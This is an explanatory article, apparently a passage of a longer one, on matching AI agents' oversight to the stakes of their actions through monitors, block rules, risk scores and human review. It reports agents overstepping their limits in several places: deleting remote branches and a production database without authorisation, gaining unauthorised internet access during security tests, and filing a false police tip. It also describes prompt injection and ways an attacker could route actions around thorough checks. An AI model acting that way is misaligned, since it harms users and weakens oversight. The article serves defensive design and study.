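# Scaling oversight and model reasoning to the stakes of an AI agent's actions

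## Why an agent's actions do not all get the same scrutiny

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, browse websites or send messages in pursuit of a user's goal, often over hundreds of steps. Most of those steps could go wrong without much harm, but a few could delete a company's records or leak its secrets. Scaling oversight to stakes means checking those few more closely, through longer reasoning by the model, a stronger automated reviewer or a person's attention, and letting the rest through with light checks or none. Some widely used coding agents already work roughly this way.

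Unlike chatbots, agents can act. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out the consensus of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, attribute the distinct risks of agents to their direct effects on the systems they connect to. An agent that gets a command wrong will run it, whereas a chatbot would only display it.

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a request, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model reads before its next step. The request can be checked before the software carries it out. An action here means one tool call that the agent has proposed and the software has not yet run.

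Developers have several ways to keep a bad action from doing damage. A sandbox is a restricted environment that the agent cannot leave without permission. It limits what a mistake can affect, so nobody has to judge each action inside it. But a sandbox is a nuisance to maintain. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes how Anthropic supervises its coding agent, the company reports that every new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. A monitor is a separate model or program that judges the agent's actions and can block them.

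The amount of reasoning an agent does can also vary. Many agents run on reasoning models, which OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes as built to spend more time thinking through context before they answer. These models generate intermediate working before they give an answer or make a tool call. The computation this takes at the time of use is called test-time compute, and many products let the user ask for more or less of it through a setting called reasoning effort.

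### One task, five actions

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug on the checkout page, clean up the old branches (parallel versions of the code) and get the fix live.

The agent starts by reading the checkout code. Reading changes nothing, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes file reads on a fixed list of tools that need no check. A file can contain a prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from its user's task), but the injection does its damage through a later action, which a check can still stop.

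Next the agent edits the file. A bad edit may break the page on the developer's own machine, but version control software, which keeps earlier versions of the code, can restore the old text. Claude Code also lets through edits inside the project folder.

The fix needs a package, a bundle of code that other people have written. Installing a package can run its code on the developer's machine, so the stakes depend on whether the developer has agreed to it. If the project's list of dependencies already names the package, the developer has in effect agreed, and Anthropic exempts that case from blocking by default. The developer has not agreed to a package whose name the agent guessed, though the command to install it may differ by only one word.

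Some of the old branches are on a shared server, where colleagues may still need them. Anthropic's internal incident log records a case in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent listed the remote ones, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete. The user may have meant only the local copies. Safety researchers call such a step overeager, meaning that it was well meant but went beyond what the user had authorised.

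Finally, the agent proposes to change the structure of the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the harm done in real sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company is a 10. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in a single call. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In Crane's account, which PC Gamer quotes, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Nobody had asked it to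 touch the live database. The incident ended well only because the cloud provider stepped in.

One way to check all five actions equally is to ask a human to approve each one. Claude Code's original default was close to this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that it sought approval for every file write and every shell command. Developers then faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and they approved 97% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that developers were careless. It is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks switched off. Requiring approval for every action can therefore result in very little scrutiny.

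The opposite approach is to check every action lightly, or not at all. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that human review of every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or in parallel, and that skipping the checks occasionally lets an agent delete a production resource. A quick look at each action would avoid the bottleneck, but a database change would get no more attention than a file read.

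The case for scrutinizing some of an agent's actions more than others is that few are dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its business customers and other developers appeared irreversible. This figure is rough because a Claude model classified each call in isolation, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful either; sending an email to a customer counts. A person who spent twenty seconds on each of 1,000 actions would need five and a half hours. If 0.8% were irreversible, the same person could instead spend five minutes on each of those eight and finish in forty minutes.

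### What can be scaled

The easiest thing to adjust is the agent's own reasoning, since that takes no second system or person. But *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), a study of where agents use computation, finds that a higher reasoning effort setting spreads the extra reasoning over many kinds of activity, such as retrieving information, interpreting results, verifying and recovering from errors, rather than just deepening the reasoning behind a single action. The proportions vary greatly with the task. Someone who wants more thought before the database change has to raise the setting at that step, or require the model to reason before calls of that type. The model doing the extra reasoning is also the one that proposed the action, so if it has misread "old branches", it may go on reasoning from the same misreading.

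A monitor adds a second check on an agent's actions. Developers can strengthen it by using a more capable model, giving it more context, or letting it reason before it decides. They can also arrange several monitors in a cascade, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, so that monitors that use little compute run first and more thorough ones review only what those pass on. Because the monitor is separate from the agent, developers can withhold material from it that may have misled the agent.

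Human involvement ranges from being able to interrupt a running agent to approving an action in advance. Unlike any model, the shop's owner knows what "old branches" was supposed to mean, but the owner's attention is the first resource to run out.

These forms of scrutiny can replace one another, and a system may choose among them for each action. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that picks one of six responses to each tool call: run it, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user what they meant, request approval, or decline to act. Routing means deciding how much scrutiny an action gets and what kind.

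### Stakes are not difficulty

Routing between language models is an established field, but its usual aim is to save money by keeping easy questions away from expensive models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys these systems and sorts them into six paradigms, built around query difficulty, human preferences, clusters of similar queries, reinforcement learning, uncertainty, and cascades. None of the six is built around stakes. Stakes are also missing from the criteria listed for ChatGPT's router in OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, which chose between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit wishes.

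A task's difficulty is how likely a model is to get it wrong, and its stakes are how much harm follows if it does. The two don't always go together. Untangling a badly written module in a scratch copy of the project is hard, but failure wastes an afternoon at most. Deleting a shared branch can do far more harm, yet it takes one short line that any model can write. A router based only on difficulty would send the module to the best model available and allow the deletion without scrutiny.

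Uncertainty has the same blind spot. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, one a search that only reads data and the other an irreversible transfer. Their remedy is to multiply. If p is the probability that an action is wrong and c is the harm it would then do, on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk is

r = p × c.

In the simulation Zhang and colleagues built to test their controller, c, which represents the stakes, lies mostly between 0.02 and 0.20 for actions that only read, and between 0.55 and 1 for irreversible ones. Within these ranges, a 20% chance of error gives a risk of at most 0.04 for a reading action and at least 0.11 for an irreversible one. An irreversible deletion may still carry little risk if the user has spelled it out in full, because p, the chance of error, is small. Stakes are thus one factor in the decision, and routing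 by difficulty or uncertainty leaves them out.

Routers generally ignore stakes, but there are exceptions. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Such messages may be easy to answer fluently, but a bad answer could do great harm. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that the switch happens one message at a time. Turley compared it to the existing routing of conversations that need extra thinking, so the same mechanism evidently serves both purposes.

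### The argument in four premises

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. They remark briefly in their closing discussion that because developers can change the amount of computation at the time of use, they can apply more of it to reasoning about safety in high-stakes settings. They did not test adjusting computation to the stakes.

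The idea is much older in human oversight. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered engineers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how much to automate each one. Oversight in proportion to risk has since become part of the law, including the European Union's AI Act.

Put together, the case for scaling scrutiny to the stakes of an agent's actions rests on four premises.

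1. High-stakes actions can be recognised cheaply before they run. Something has to tell the database change from the file edit, and if that takes as much work as a thorough check, the scheme saves nothing.
2. Extra scrutiny lowers the miss rate where it is spent. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. Longer reasoning, a stronger monitor or a human reviewer must actually catch more of them.
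3. Scrutiny is scarce, so concentrating it beats spreading it evenly. Computation costs money and delay, and people tire. If thorough checks were free, the sensible policy would be to apply them to everything.
4. Those who would gain from light scrutiny cannot control the routing. They include an outsider who plants a prompt injection, and possibly the agent itself, if it pursues an aim that its user does not share.

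A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Let d be the share of dangerous actions that the routing sends to the thorough check, and let the two kinds of check have their own miss rates. Counting every dangerous action alike, the miss rate of the whole system is

M = d × (miss rate of the thorough check) + (1 − d) × (miss rate of the light check).

Suppose the light check misses half of the dangerous actions sent to it and the thorough check misses a tenth. If the routing sends 90% of dangerous actions to the thorough check, the system misses 14% of them. That is close to the 10% it would miss by checking everything thoroughly, and it takes much less work if few harmless actions get the thorough check too. If the routing sends only half of the dangerous actions to the thorough check, the system misses 30%. Even a perfect thorough check would only reduce that to 25%,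 because the light check would still miss half of the dangerous actions sent to it. An attacker who can lower d, the share of dangerous actions sent to the thorough check, therefore doesn't need to defeat that check.

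## What makes an action high-stakes, and how systems classify it

A system can match scrutiny to stakes only if it can rate an action's stakes before running it. The stakes are the harm the action would do if it were wrong, and they depend on severity, reach and reversibility. Severity is how bad the harm would be for each person or system affected. Reach, which engineers often call the blast radius, is how many people or systems would be affected. Reversibility is whether anyone could undo the harm, and how much time, effort and money that would take.

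An action can be bad on some of these counts and mild on others. If the shop's agent emails the wrong opening hours to all 40,000 customers, the harm to each is slight, but it is widespread and nobody can unsend the email. If the agent deletes the only copy of a week's code, the harm is severe and permanent but affects only one developer.

Anthropic grades harm on a scale from 0 to 10, which combines all this into one number. Reach and permanence increase together along the scale, from an overwritten scratch file to a leak of a company's entire source code, so it is little help in rating the lost week of code, which is permanent but affects only one machine. Anthropic also has a model apply the scale to sessions after the fact, which is easier than rating an action in advance because the record may already show which database a command hit.

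### Probability, authorisation and uncertainty

An action's stakes, its probability of doing harm, whether the user authorised it, and the model's own uncertainty can each change while the others stay fixed, but it is easy to confuse stakes with the other three.

Suppose a user at a shop asks an agent to empty a table of customers, and the agent writes the command. In one session the table is in a test copy of the database, and in another it is in the live database. The request, the command and the chance of a mistake are the same, so only the stakes differ. A mistake could erase the shop's customer records in the live database but would do no harm in the test copy.

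Two actions can differ in their probability of harm even when a failure would do the same damage. For example, if a user asks an agent to change a live database, a version of the script that has never run is more likely to fail than one that has already run cleanly on a copy of the data, even if the agent is equally confident in both.

Suppose nobody has touched a shared branch in a year. In one session, the user names the branch and asks the agent to delete it. In another, the user only asks the agent to clean up, and the agent chooses to delete the same branch. The deletion is equally unlikely to hurt anyone in both sessions, but the user authorised it only in the first.

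Uncertainty is a property of the model, not the action. Two models may prepare the same payment to the correct account number, one nearly sure of the number and the other less sure. A model can also be confident but wrong about the stakes. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions includes honest mistakes in which an agent assumes that a resource is only for testing, though other people share it.

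These distinctions matter because each problem has its own remedy. A backup lowers the stakes, and a trial run lowers the probability of harm. A model that is unsure can reason for longer or look something up. More reasoning can't supply missing permission, so somebody has to ask the user. Anthropic grades harm and permission separately, using one scale from 0 to 10 for harm and another for how explicitly the user asked for the action.

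Some monitors estimate the probability of harm but not its severity. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) starts from an expert's definition of unsafe states. It estimates from recorded runs how often an agent moves from one state to another, and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. If the expert has marked both a scorched pan and a house fire simply as "unsafe", the monitor treats them alike.

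### Lists and boundaries

The easiest way to classify an action is to look up the tool on a fixed list, as Claude Code does with file reads, text search and code navigation. A list can also include dangerous actions, such as the commands in Anthropic's documentation that would delete a whole disk or a user's home folder. By default, no mode of Claude Code approves those commands automatically.

Lists work well for tools that do one kind of thing, but a coding agent does much of its work through a shell, which runs whatever command the agent types. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule to let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Claude Code ignores these broad rules in auto mode, where a monitor replaces approval prompts,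 because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the monitor.

A command can look more or less dangerous than it is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 coding-agent actions for testing monitors and deliberately included some harmless ones that look dangerous. One is a forced deletion of an entire folder that holds only downloaded packages, which can be downloaded again.

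A system can also judge an action's stakes by whether it crosses a boundary. Actions that stay inside a sandbox or project folder run without review, and a monitor or a person checks the rest. This measures an action's reach reasonably well but its reversibility poorly. For example, `git reset --hard` stays inside the project but can discard work that the developer has not yet saved to version control. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code look for such work before running a command like this and tell the monitor what it found.

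An action inside the boundary may also have an effect outside it later. For example, an agent can make a local edit to the file that tells a server how to build and test the project. When the server runs the file, it may send a password to an outside address. Anthropic's rules cover this when the agent commits or pushes the change, whether or not that step causes the server to run the file.

A system may also misjudge the stakes of an action because a sandbox is not as isolated as everyone thinks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them on the open internet. The same commands can be harmless against a simulated server and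 possibly criminal against a real one, and a router that trusted the sandbox label would have sent them all to light checks. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity, so failures this bad appear to be rare there.

### Rules about effects

In auto mode, Claude Code's monitor applies rules about what an action does, whichever tool does it. It must judge the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and it judges a string of commands as one action. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that works with several coding agents and translates every action into a description of the capability it requests, its target and its scope. A deletion then gets the same description whether the agent types it into a shell, puts it in a helper script or uses a dedicated tool.

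When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it had more than twenty default block rules, in four groups:

- **Destroy or exfiltrate:** overwriting the history of a shared project, deleting cloud storage in bulk, or sending internal data outside.
- **Degrade security posture:** switching off logs, installing a way to get back into the machine later, or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Cross trust boundaries:** running code copied from an outside project, searching stores of credentials for one that works, or sending data to a service the user never named.
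- **Bypass review or affect others:** pushing changes straight to the main branch, releasing software to production, or altering shared resources that the agent did not create.

The monitor first compares an action with these rules, then checks for exceptions, such as the one for packages the project already lists, and then considers what the user asked for.

Switching off a log, which belongs to the second group, harms nobody at the time but makes later damage harder to notice. Its stakes would be near zero if only immediate effects counted, so a sensible rating also has to include what an action makes possible.

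Rules about effects are hard to apply when the monitor cannot determine what the effect would be. For example, a command may delete the folder named in a variable when nothing in the conversation gives the variable a value. Anthropic's current rules block that command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it. This treats unknown stakes as high, a precaution that adds little work because the agent can usually repeat the command with the path filled in.

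### Scores

A system can also use a model or a formula to score each action, then compare the score with a threshold to decide what to do. Turan built the simplest version. Fixed rules score the clear cases, a language model rates the remaining actions from 0 to 100, and any action at or above the threshold goes to a human.

Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate score in ClawSentry, based on six dimensions.

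| Dimension | What it rates | Example of a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| D1: tool danger | What the tool is capable of | A shell acting on a system resource |
| D2: target sensitivity | The security role of the file or resource | A folder of login keys |
| D3: command danger | Destructive patterns in the command | Deleting a folder and everything under it |
| D4: session history | Recent high-risk decisions in the session | Several risky actions, then an attempt to pack up data and send it out |
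| D5: agent trust | How far the operator trusts the agent and its workspace | No trust level on record |
| D6: injection evidence | Signs of planted instructions | A document containing hidden commands |

In the high-security setting that Wang and colleagues list for their benchmarks, the software first calculates a base score

B = 0.40 × max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5

and then adjusts it for signs of prompt injection:

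S = B × (1 + 0.70 × D6 / 3).

A total of 0.50 marks medium risk, 1.20 high and 1.80 critical. The formula takes the largest of D1, D2 and D3 because they often describe the same danger, and adding them would count it three times.

Suppose an action rates 3 on its worst dimension among D1 to D3, 1 for session history and 0 for agent trust. Its base score is 1.45, which is classified as high. If the agent has just read a document with strong signs of planted instructions, so that D6 is 3, the score rises to about 2.47, which is classified as critical. The same document would not change a base score of 0, because D6 acts as a multiplier.

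D1 to D3 describe stakes, while the other three concern how likely something is to have gone wrong. This makes the total closer to risk, the product of probability and stakes, than to stakes alone. No dimension measures reach or reversibility directly, and none records what the user asked for. An operator can separately specify, before a session, what the task is allowed to access or change, and nothing the agent reads during the session can widen that permission.

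Using a dangerous tool on credentials is rated critical regardless of the score, while reading an ordinary project file is normally rated low. If the fixed rules leave an action unclear, a language model classifies it, followed if necessary by a second model that can gather evidence but cannot change anything.

Wang and colleagues restrict how these later checks may revise the first rating. The language model can raise the rating freely, but it can lower it only with a separately validated clearance tied to that particular action and its effect. Even then, it cannot override a finding that the fixed rules treat as hard evidence. If the language model fails to respond, the first rating stands. This asymmetry makes sense because a model that reviews an action in context may have to read text written by an attacker who wants the rating lowered. The drawback is that a false alarm from the fixed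 rules is difficult to clear. By contrast, the slower stage of Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code exists largely to clear false alarms from the fast stage.

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry against poisoned skills. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent installs, and poisoned ones have been tampered with by an attacker. Across five combinations of agent and model, attackers achieved their goal in 33.5% to 49.7% of attempts without ClawSentry and 9.09% to 15.03% with it. With clean skills, the protected agents still completed 98.7% of their tasks. With poisoned skills, they completed 5 to 14.7 percentage points fewer of the users' legitimate tasks than unprotected agents did.

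The language model reviewed only 13.8% of the volume that the fixed rules handled, which supports the premise that a system can sort actions with little computation. But the attack figures also reflect a review of every package before its first use, so they don't show how accurate the six ratings are by themselves.

### Three hard cases

Pushing code means sending saved changes to a repository, a shared store for a project's files. Pushing to a team's private repository is routine, but the same command may publish the company's code if the repository is public, and deleting the code afterwards does not recover copies that strangers have made. The command's wording may not show which kind of repository it is. Anthropic's Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. If the destination's status is still unknown, the monitor does not block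 the push for that reason alone and judges the content under its other rules. Blocking every such push would probably interrupt a lot of ordinary work. By contrast, the monitor blocks a deletion if its target is unknown.

A harder problem arises when a user says "clean up the PR" and the agent force-pushes. A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review. A force-push overwrites the version on the server, and possibly other people's work. The request plausibly covers tidying the code, but the user did not mention overwriting anything.

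Anthropic reviewed overeager actions that its monitor had wrongly allowed. In most of these misses, the monitor had identified the force-push, deletion or infrastructure change as dangerous, but had then treated a vague request, or the user's approval of a similar earlier action, as permission. The sample is probably small, since Anthropic's test set held only 52 real overeager actions and the monitor missed 17% of them, or about nine.

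Permission can also cover an action without covering its target. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched for jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the job the agent chose could have been a colleague's.

The finding is fairly encouraging for routing, because a router only has to detect that a force-push is dangerous and pass it on, and the monitor usually detected the danger. The error came when the monitor decided whether to block the action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

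Anthropic's current rules require users to be more specific when they approve an action. According to its documentation, an approval must name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. Users can't approve sending code or secrets outside while in auto mode. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the monitor doesn't have to judge whether they consented to one of the most damaging kinds of action.

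Both of these cases involve commands that engineers already know to be risky. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was doing an exercise that involved making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, it filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

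Agents submit web forms routinely, so a list of tools would not have flagged this submission. A sandbox boundary would not have helped either, because the exercise took place on live websites. A rule about effects would have caught the tip only if whoever wrote the rule had anticipated false reports to the authorities. A model that read the page would have had the best chance of catching it. But Claude Code's monitor, for example, does not receive the contents of web pages, because they may contain planted instructions. It would have had to judge from the text the agent typed and perhaps the page's address.

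Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four categories of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of all the cases found as minimal. That assessment covers what happened, but the stakes were higher when the agent submitted the form, because investigators might have spent time on the tip or a family might have heard of it. A spam filter prevented both, but the agent had no way to count on one.

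### Harmless steps that add up

All the methods described so far rate one action at a time. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail. An agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

The stakes of an action therefore depend on what earlier actions have left behind. A public link to an empty folder is harmless. A monitor with access to the folder's contents could still stop the last step, but one that checks only the command would lack that information. A simple tally of past risk doesn't solve this. ClawSentry's rating for session history counts recent high-risk events and unusual bursts of activity, so a few quiet, low-rated steps would hardly change it.

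Lin and colleagues instead train a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the agent's session. Before each action, the network predicts the state that the action would lead to and produces two scores, one for an immediate hazard and one for signs that the session is heading towards a hazard. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues label the hazardous step and the three steps before it. The step just before the hazard gets a target of 1, the one before that about 0.51, and the earliest about 0.26. The system blocks an action if its score for immediate hazard is high. If the evidence is weaker but has built up over several steps, the system puts the action on hold.

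On SafetyDrift, a benchmark for risks that build up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe sessions, on average 3.63 steps ahead, and interrupted 3.7% of safe sessions. However, the test was small. The detection and false-alarm rates Lin and colleagues report for every system on this benchmark fit 27 unsafe and 27 safe sessions, so 96.3% is probably 26 out of 27.

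DreamGuard performed much worse on other benchmarks. On ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks, misuse of credentials and similar attacks, it acted before the first hazardous step in only 34.8% of unsafe sessions, although it intervened at some point in 77.2%. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injections, it interrupted 29.4% of safe sessions. Part of the gap arises because these benchmarks consist mainly of hazards that give little warning. But Lin and colleagues also trained the system and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift alone, so it may have learned only how risk builds up in that dataset.

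DreamGuard also ran live alongside an agent based on GPT-5.1, on 100 cases drawn from ASSE-Security. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 35 ended safely with DreamGuard and 9 without any guard. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without it. This is a real improvement in safety with little loss in harmless tasks completed, though more than a quarter of the unsafe cases still ended unsafely with DreamGuard.

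Risk can also build up while an agent does nothing. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The danger grows while the stove is unattended, but there is no new action to check. Their monitor tracks the state of the house as well as the robot's actions, so it can react to the passing of time. In tests where the monitor prompted household agents to reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37%, and the agents completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without it.

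### How far judges agree

Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires correct answers to compare it with. Turan tested how reliable such answers are by having three language models sort the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and blocked. One model played a cautious reviewer, one a pragmatic reviewer, and one a reviewer who was strict about compliance.

Their agreement came to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures agreement among three or more judges after discounting what chance alone would produce:

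κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If judges would agree on 40% of comparisons by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed on about 71%. Turan calls this moderate agreement. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly closely, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer agreed less with the other two, with a kappa of 0.42 with the cautious reviewer and 0.47 with the strict one. It called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious reviewer called only 45 safe.

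Turan concludes that no single correct label exists. The figures are weak evidence for this because the reviewers were instructed to differ in how cautious they were, which built in some of the disagreement. The actions were also chosen to be difficult, and 54 were deliberately ambiguous. Turan's own labels, which the majority of the three reviewers matched 74% of the time, are one person's judgment. Turan uses the same 125 actions to model the cost of escalation, so these doubts also apply to that model.

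Human labellers have agreed more closely when identifying the first hazardous step in an agent session. Lin and colleagues had two people independently review sessions from three benchmarks. On whether a session contained a hazardous step, Cohen's kappa, the version of the statistic for two judges, was between 0.84 and 0.88. The two picked exactly the same step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases. Agreement may be somewhat inflated because GPT-5.1 had labelled the steps first and both people started from its suggestions. The labelling rules also required a concrete hazard and excluded steps that merely looked sensitive, which removed many of the borderline cases that Turan had sought out.

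Neither study measured how consistently people rate stakes on a graded scale. Together, though, they suggest that judges can largely agree on whether an action leads to harm, but agree less on how much danger justifies stopping it. That threshold is a policy choice, and it can change. For example, Anthropic's original block rules counted a push straight to a project's main branch as bypassing review, but its current rules allow such pushes by default in the repository where the agent is working.

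## When extra scrutiny is worth its cost

A system that rates stakes correctly must still decide how much to check each action. Checks cost money, take time, and sometimes stop harmless work. The usual way to weigh these drawbacks against the harm that checks prevent is to compare expected costs, which are averages over many similar actions.

Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful and would cause a loss of L dollars if it were. L represents the stakes, this time in money. A check has a price c, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, and stopping a harmless action costs B in delay and annoyance. The expected cost of using the check is

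c + p·m·L + (1 − p)·f·B.

The system pays the price c every time. The middle term is the loss from harmful actions that the check lets through, and the last term is the cost of the harmless ones it stops. A thorough check is therefore worth using in place of a light one when

p·L·(m of light − m of thorough) > (c of thorough − c of light) + (1 − p)·B·(f of thorough − f of light).

The left side is the extra harm that the thorough check prevents, and the right side is its added price plus its added false alarms. The stakes, L, appear only on the left, where they are multiplied by the reduction in the miss rate. If the thorough check misses as many dangerous actions as the light one, the left side is zero however large L is, so high stakes alone don't justify escalation.

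*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result for a junior agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. When the junior has no further work to pay for, it should hand over if its confidence in its own answer is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the probability that the senior gets the task right and γ is the price of asking. Suppose that q is 95% and asking costs $4. If an error costs $10, the junior should ask when it is less than 55% sure. If an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 94.6%. It then creeps towards 95% but never passes it. A junior that is 97% sure, and is right about that, should carry on even with a billion dollars at stake, because the senior is more likely to get it wrong.

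### A worked example

The example below uses invented prices and miss rates and leaves out false alarms. Each action has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The last two columns give the expected cost per action.

| Check | Price | Miss rate | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 100% | $1.00 | $1,000.00 |
| Fast check | $0.001 | 30% | $0.30 | $300.00 |
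| Reasoning monitor | $0.05 | 10% | $0.15 | $100.05 |
| Fresh human | $4 | 5% | $4.05 | $54.00 |
| Tired human | $4 | 60% | $4.60 | $604.00 |

With $1,000 at stake, the expected loss is $1, and the reasoning monitor is the best choice. A fresh human reviewer would catch slightly more but costs $4. With $1,000,000 at stake, the expected loss is $1,000, and the fresh human reviewer is the best choice.

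Under the rule, moving from the fast check to the monitor costs an extra 4.9 cents and cuts the miss rate by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile once p × L exceeds about 25 cents. Moving from the monitor to the human costs another $3.95 and cuts the miss rate by only 5 points, so it is worthwhile when p × L exceeds $79, or a possible loss of $79,000 at a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm.

A tired human who misses 60% of dangerous actions does worse than the monitor's fast check at both levels of stakes, and the gap grows as the stakes rise. With $1,000,000 at stake, the human is a better choice than the monitor only if they miss fewer than 9.6% of dangerous actions.

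This assumes that the human's answer replaces the monitor's. If either could block the action, and their mistakes were unrelated, adding the tired human would cut the miss rate from 10% to 6%. The expected cost would be about $64, less than with the monitor alone. So a poor reviewer can help as a second veto, but does harm when the system treats their approval as final.

### Prices and errors of real monitors

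*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost and error rates of monitors that judge an agent's tool calls before the calls run. The agents were testing the security of computer systems, on tasks designed to tempt them to exceed what the user had allowed. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 calls, of which 7.7% were violations.

GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, caught 87% of the violations for $0.0032 a call. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% for $0.0042. The price difference is a tenth of a cent per call, so false alarms matter much more than price. The published figures imply that the GLM monitor stopped about 7% of permitted calls and the Opus monitor about 12.5%. Switching to Opus would catch about five more violations per 1,000 calls and stop about 50 more permitted calls. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than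 about nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

That is a low bar for a security breach, but violations were unusually common in this dataset. When violations are rarer, the case for a stricter monitor depends more on its false alarms. If only one call in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, a missed violation would have to be more than 700 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the stricter monitor.

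Spending more on a monitor doesn't guarantee that it will miss fewer violations. The Opus monitor caught 94% of violations when given only the study's general ground rules, the user's request and the proposed call. With the full transcript, it cost $0.0176 a call, more than four times as much, and caught only 84%, though its false alarms also fell.

Longer reasoning can have a similar drawback. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined to answer, for example because information was missing. The scoring weighted each wrong answer by its likely consequences, as estimated by language models. Turning on reasoning in one model, MiMo V2.5, raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 60% to 74%. But it declined only 58% of the questions it should have, down from 82%, and its overall score fell from 0.75 to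 0.69. Of the three other models in this test, one improved slightly and two barely changed. The test used questions rather than agent actions, but it shows why a system's designers have to measure the fall in serious errors instead of assuming it.

If thorough checks are cheap enough, there is little reason to reserve them for high-stakes actions. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, recommend using the most powerful model for most meaningful work, because errors usually cost far more than computation. On hard mathematics problems, ignoring delay, a strong model alone generally beat a cascade, which tries a weaker model first, once an error cost more than $0.10. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $1,000. One cascade stayed ahead even when errors cost $10,000, because its first model was unusually good at detecting its own mistakes.

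This is a serious objection to routing between monitors that each cost a fraction of a cent. It is weaker for an agent's routine actions, which go wrong much less often than answers to hard mathematics problems. It doesn't apply to human review, because people can't review every action at that price.

### Spending a fixed amount of attention

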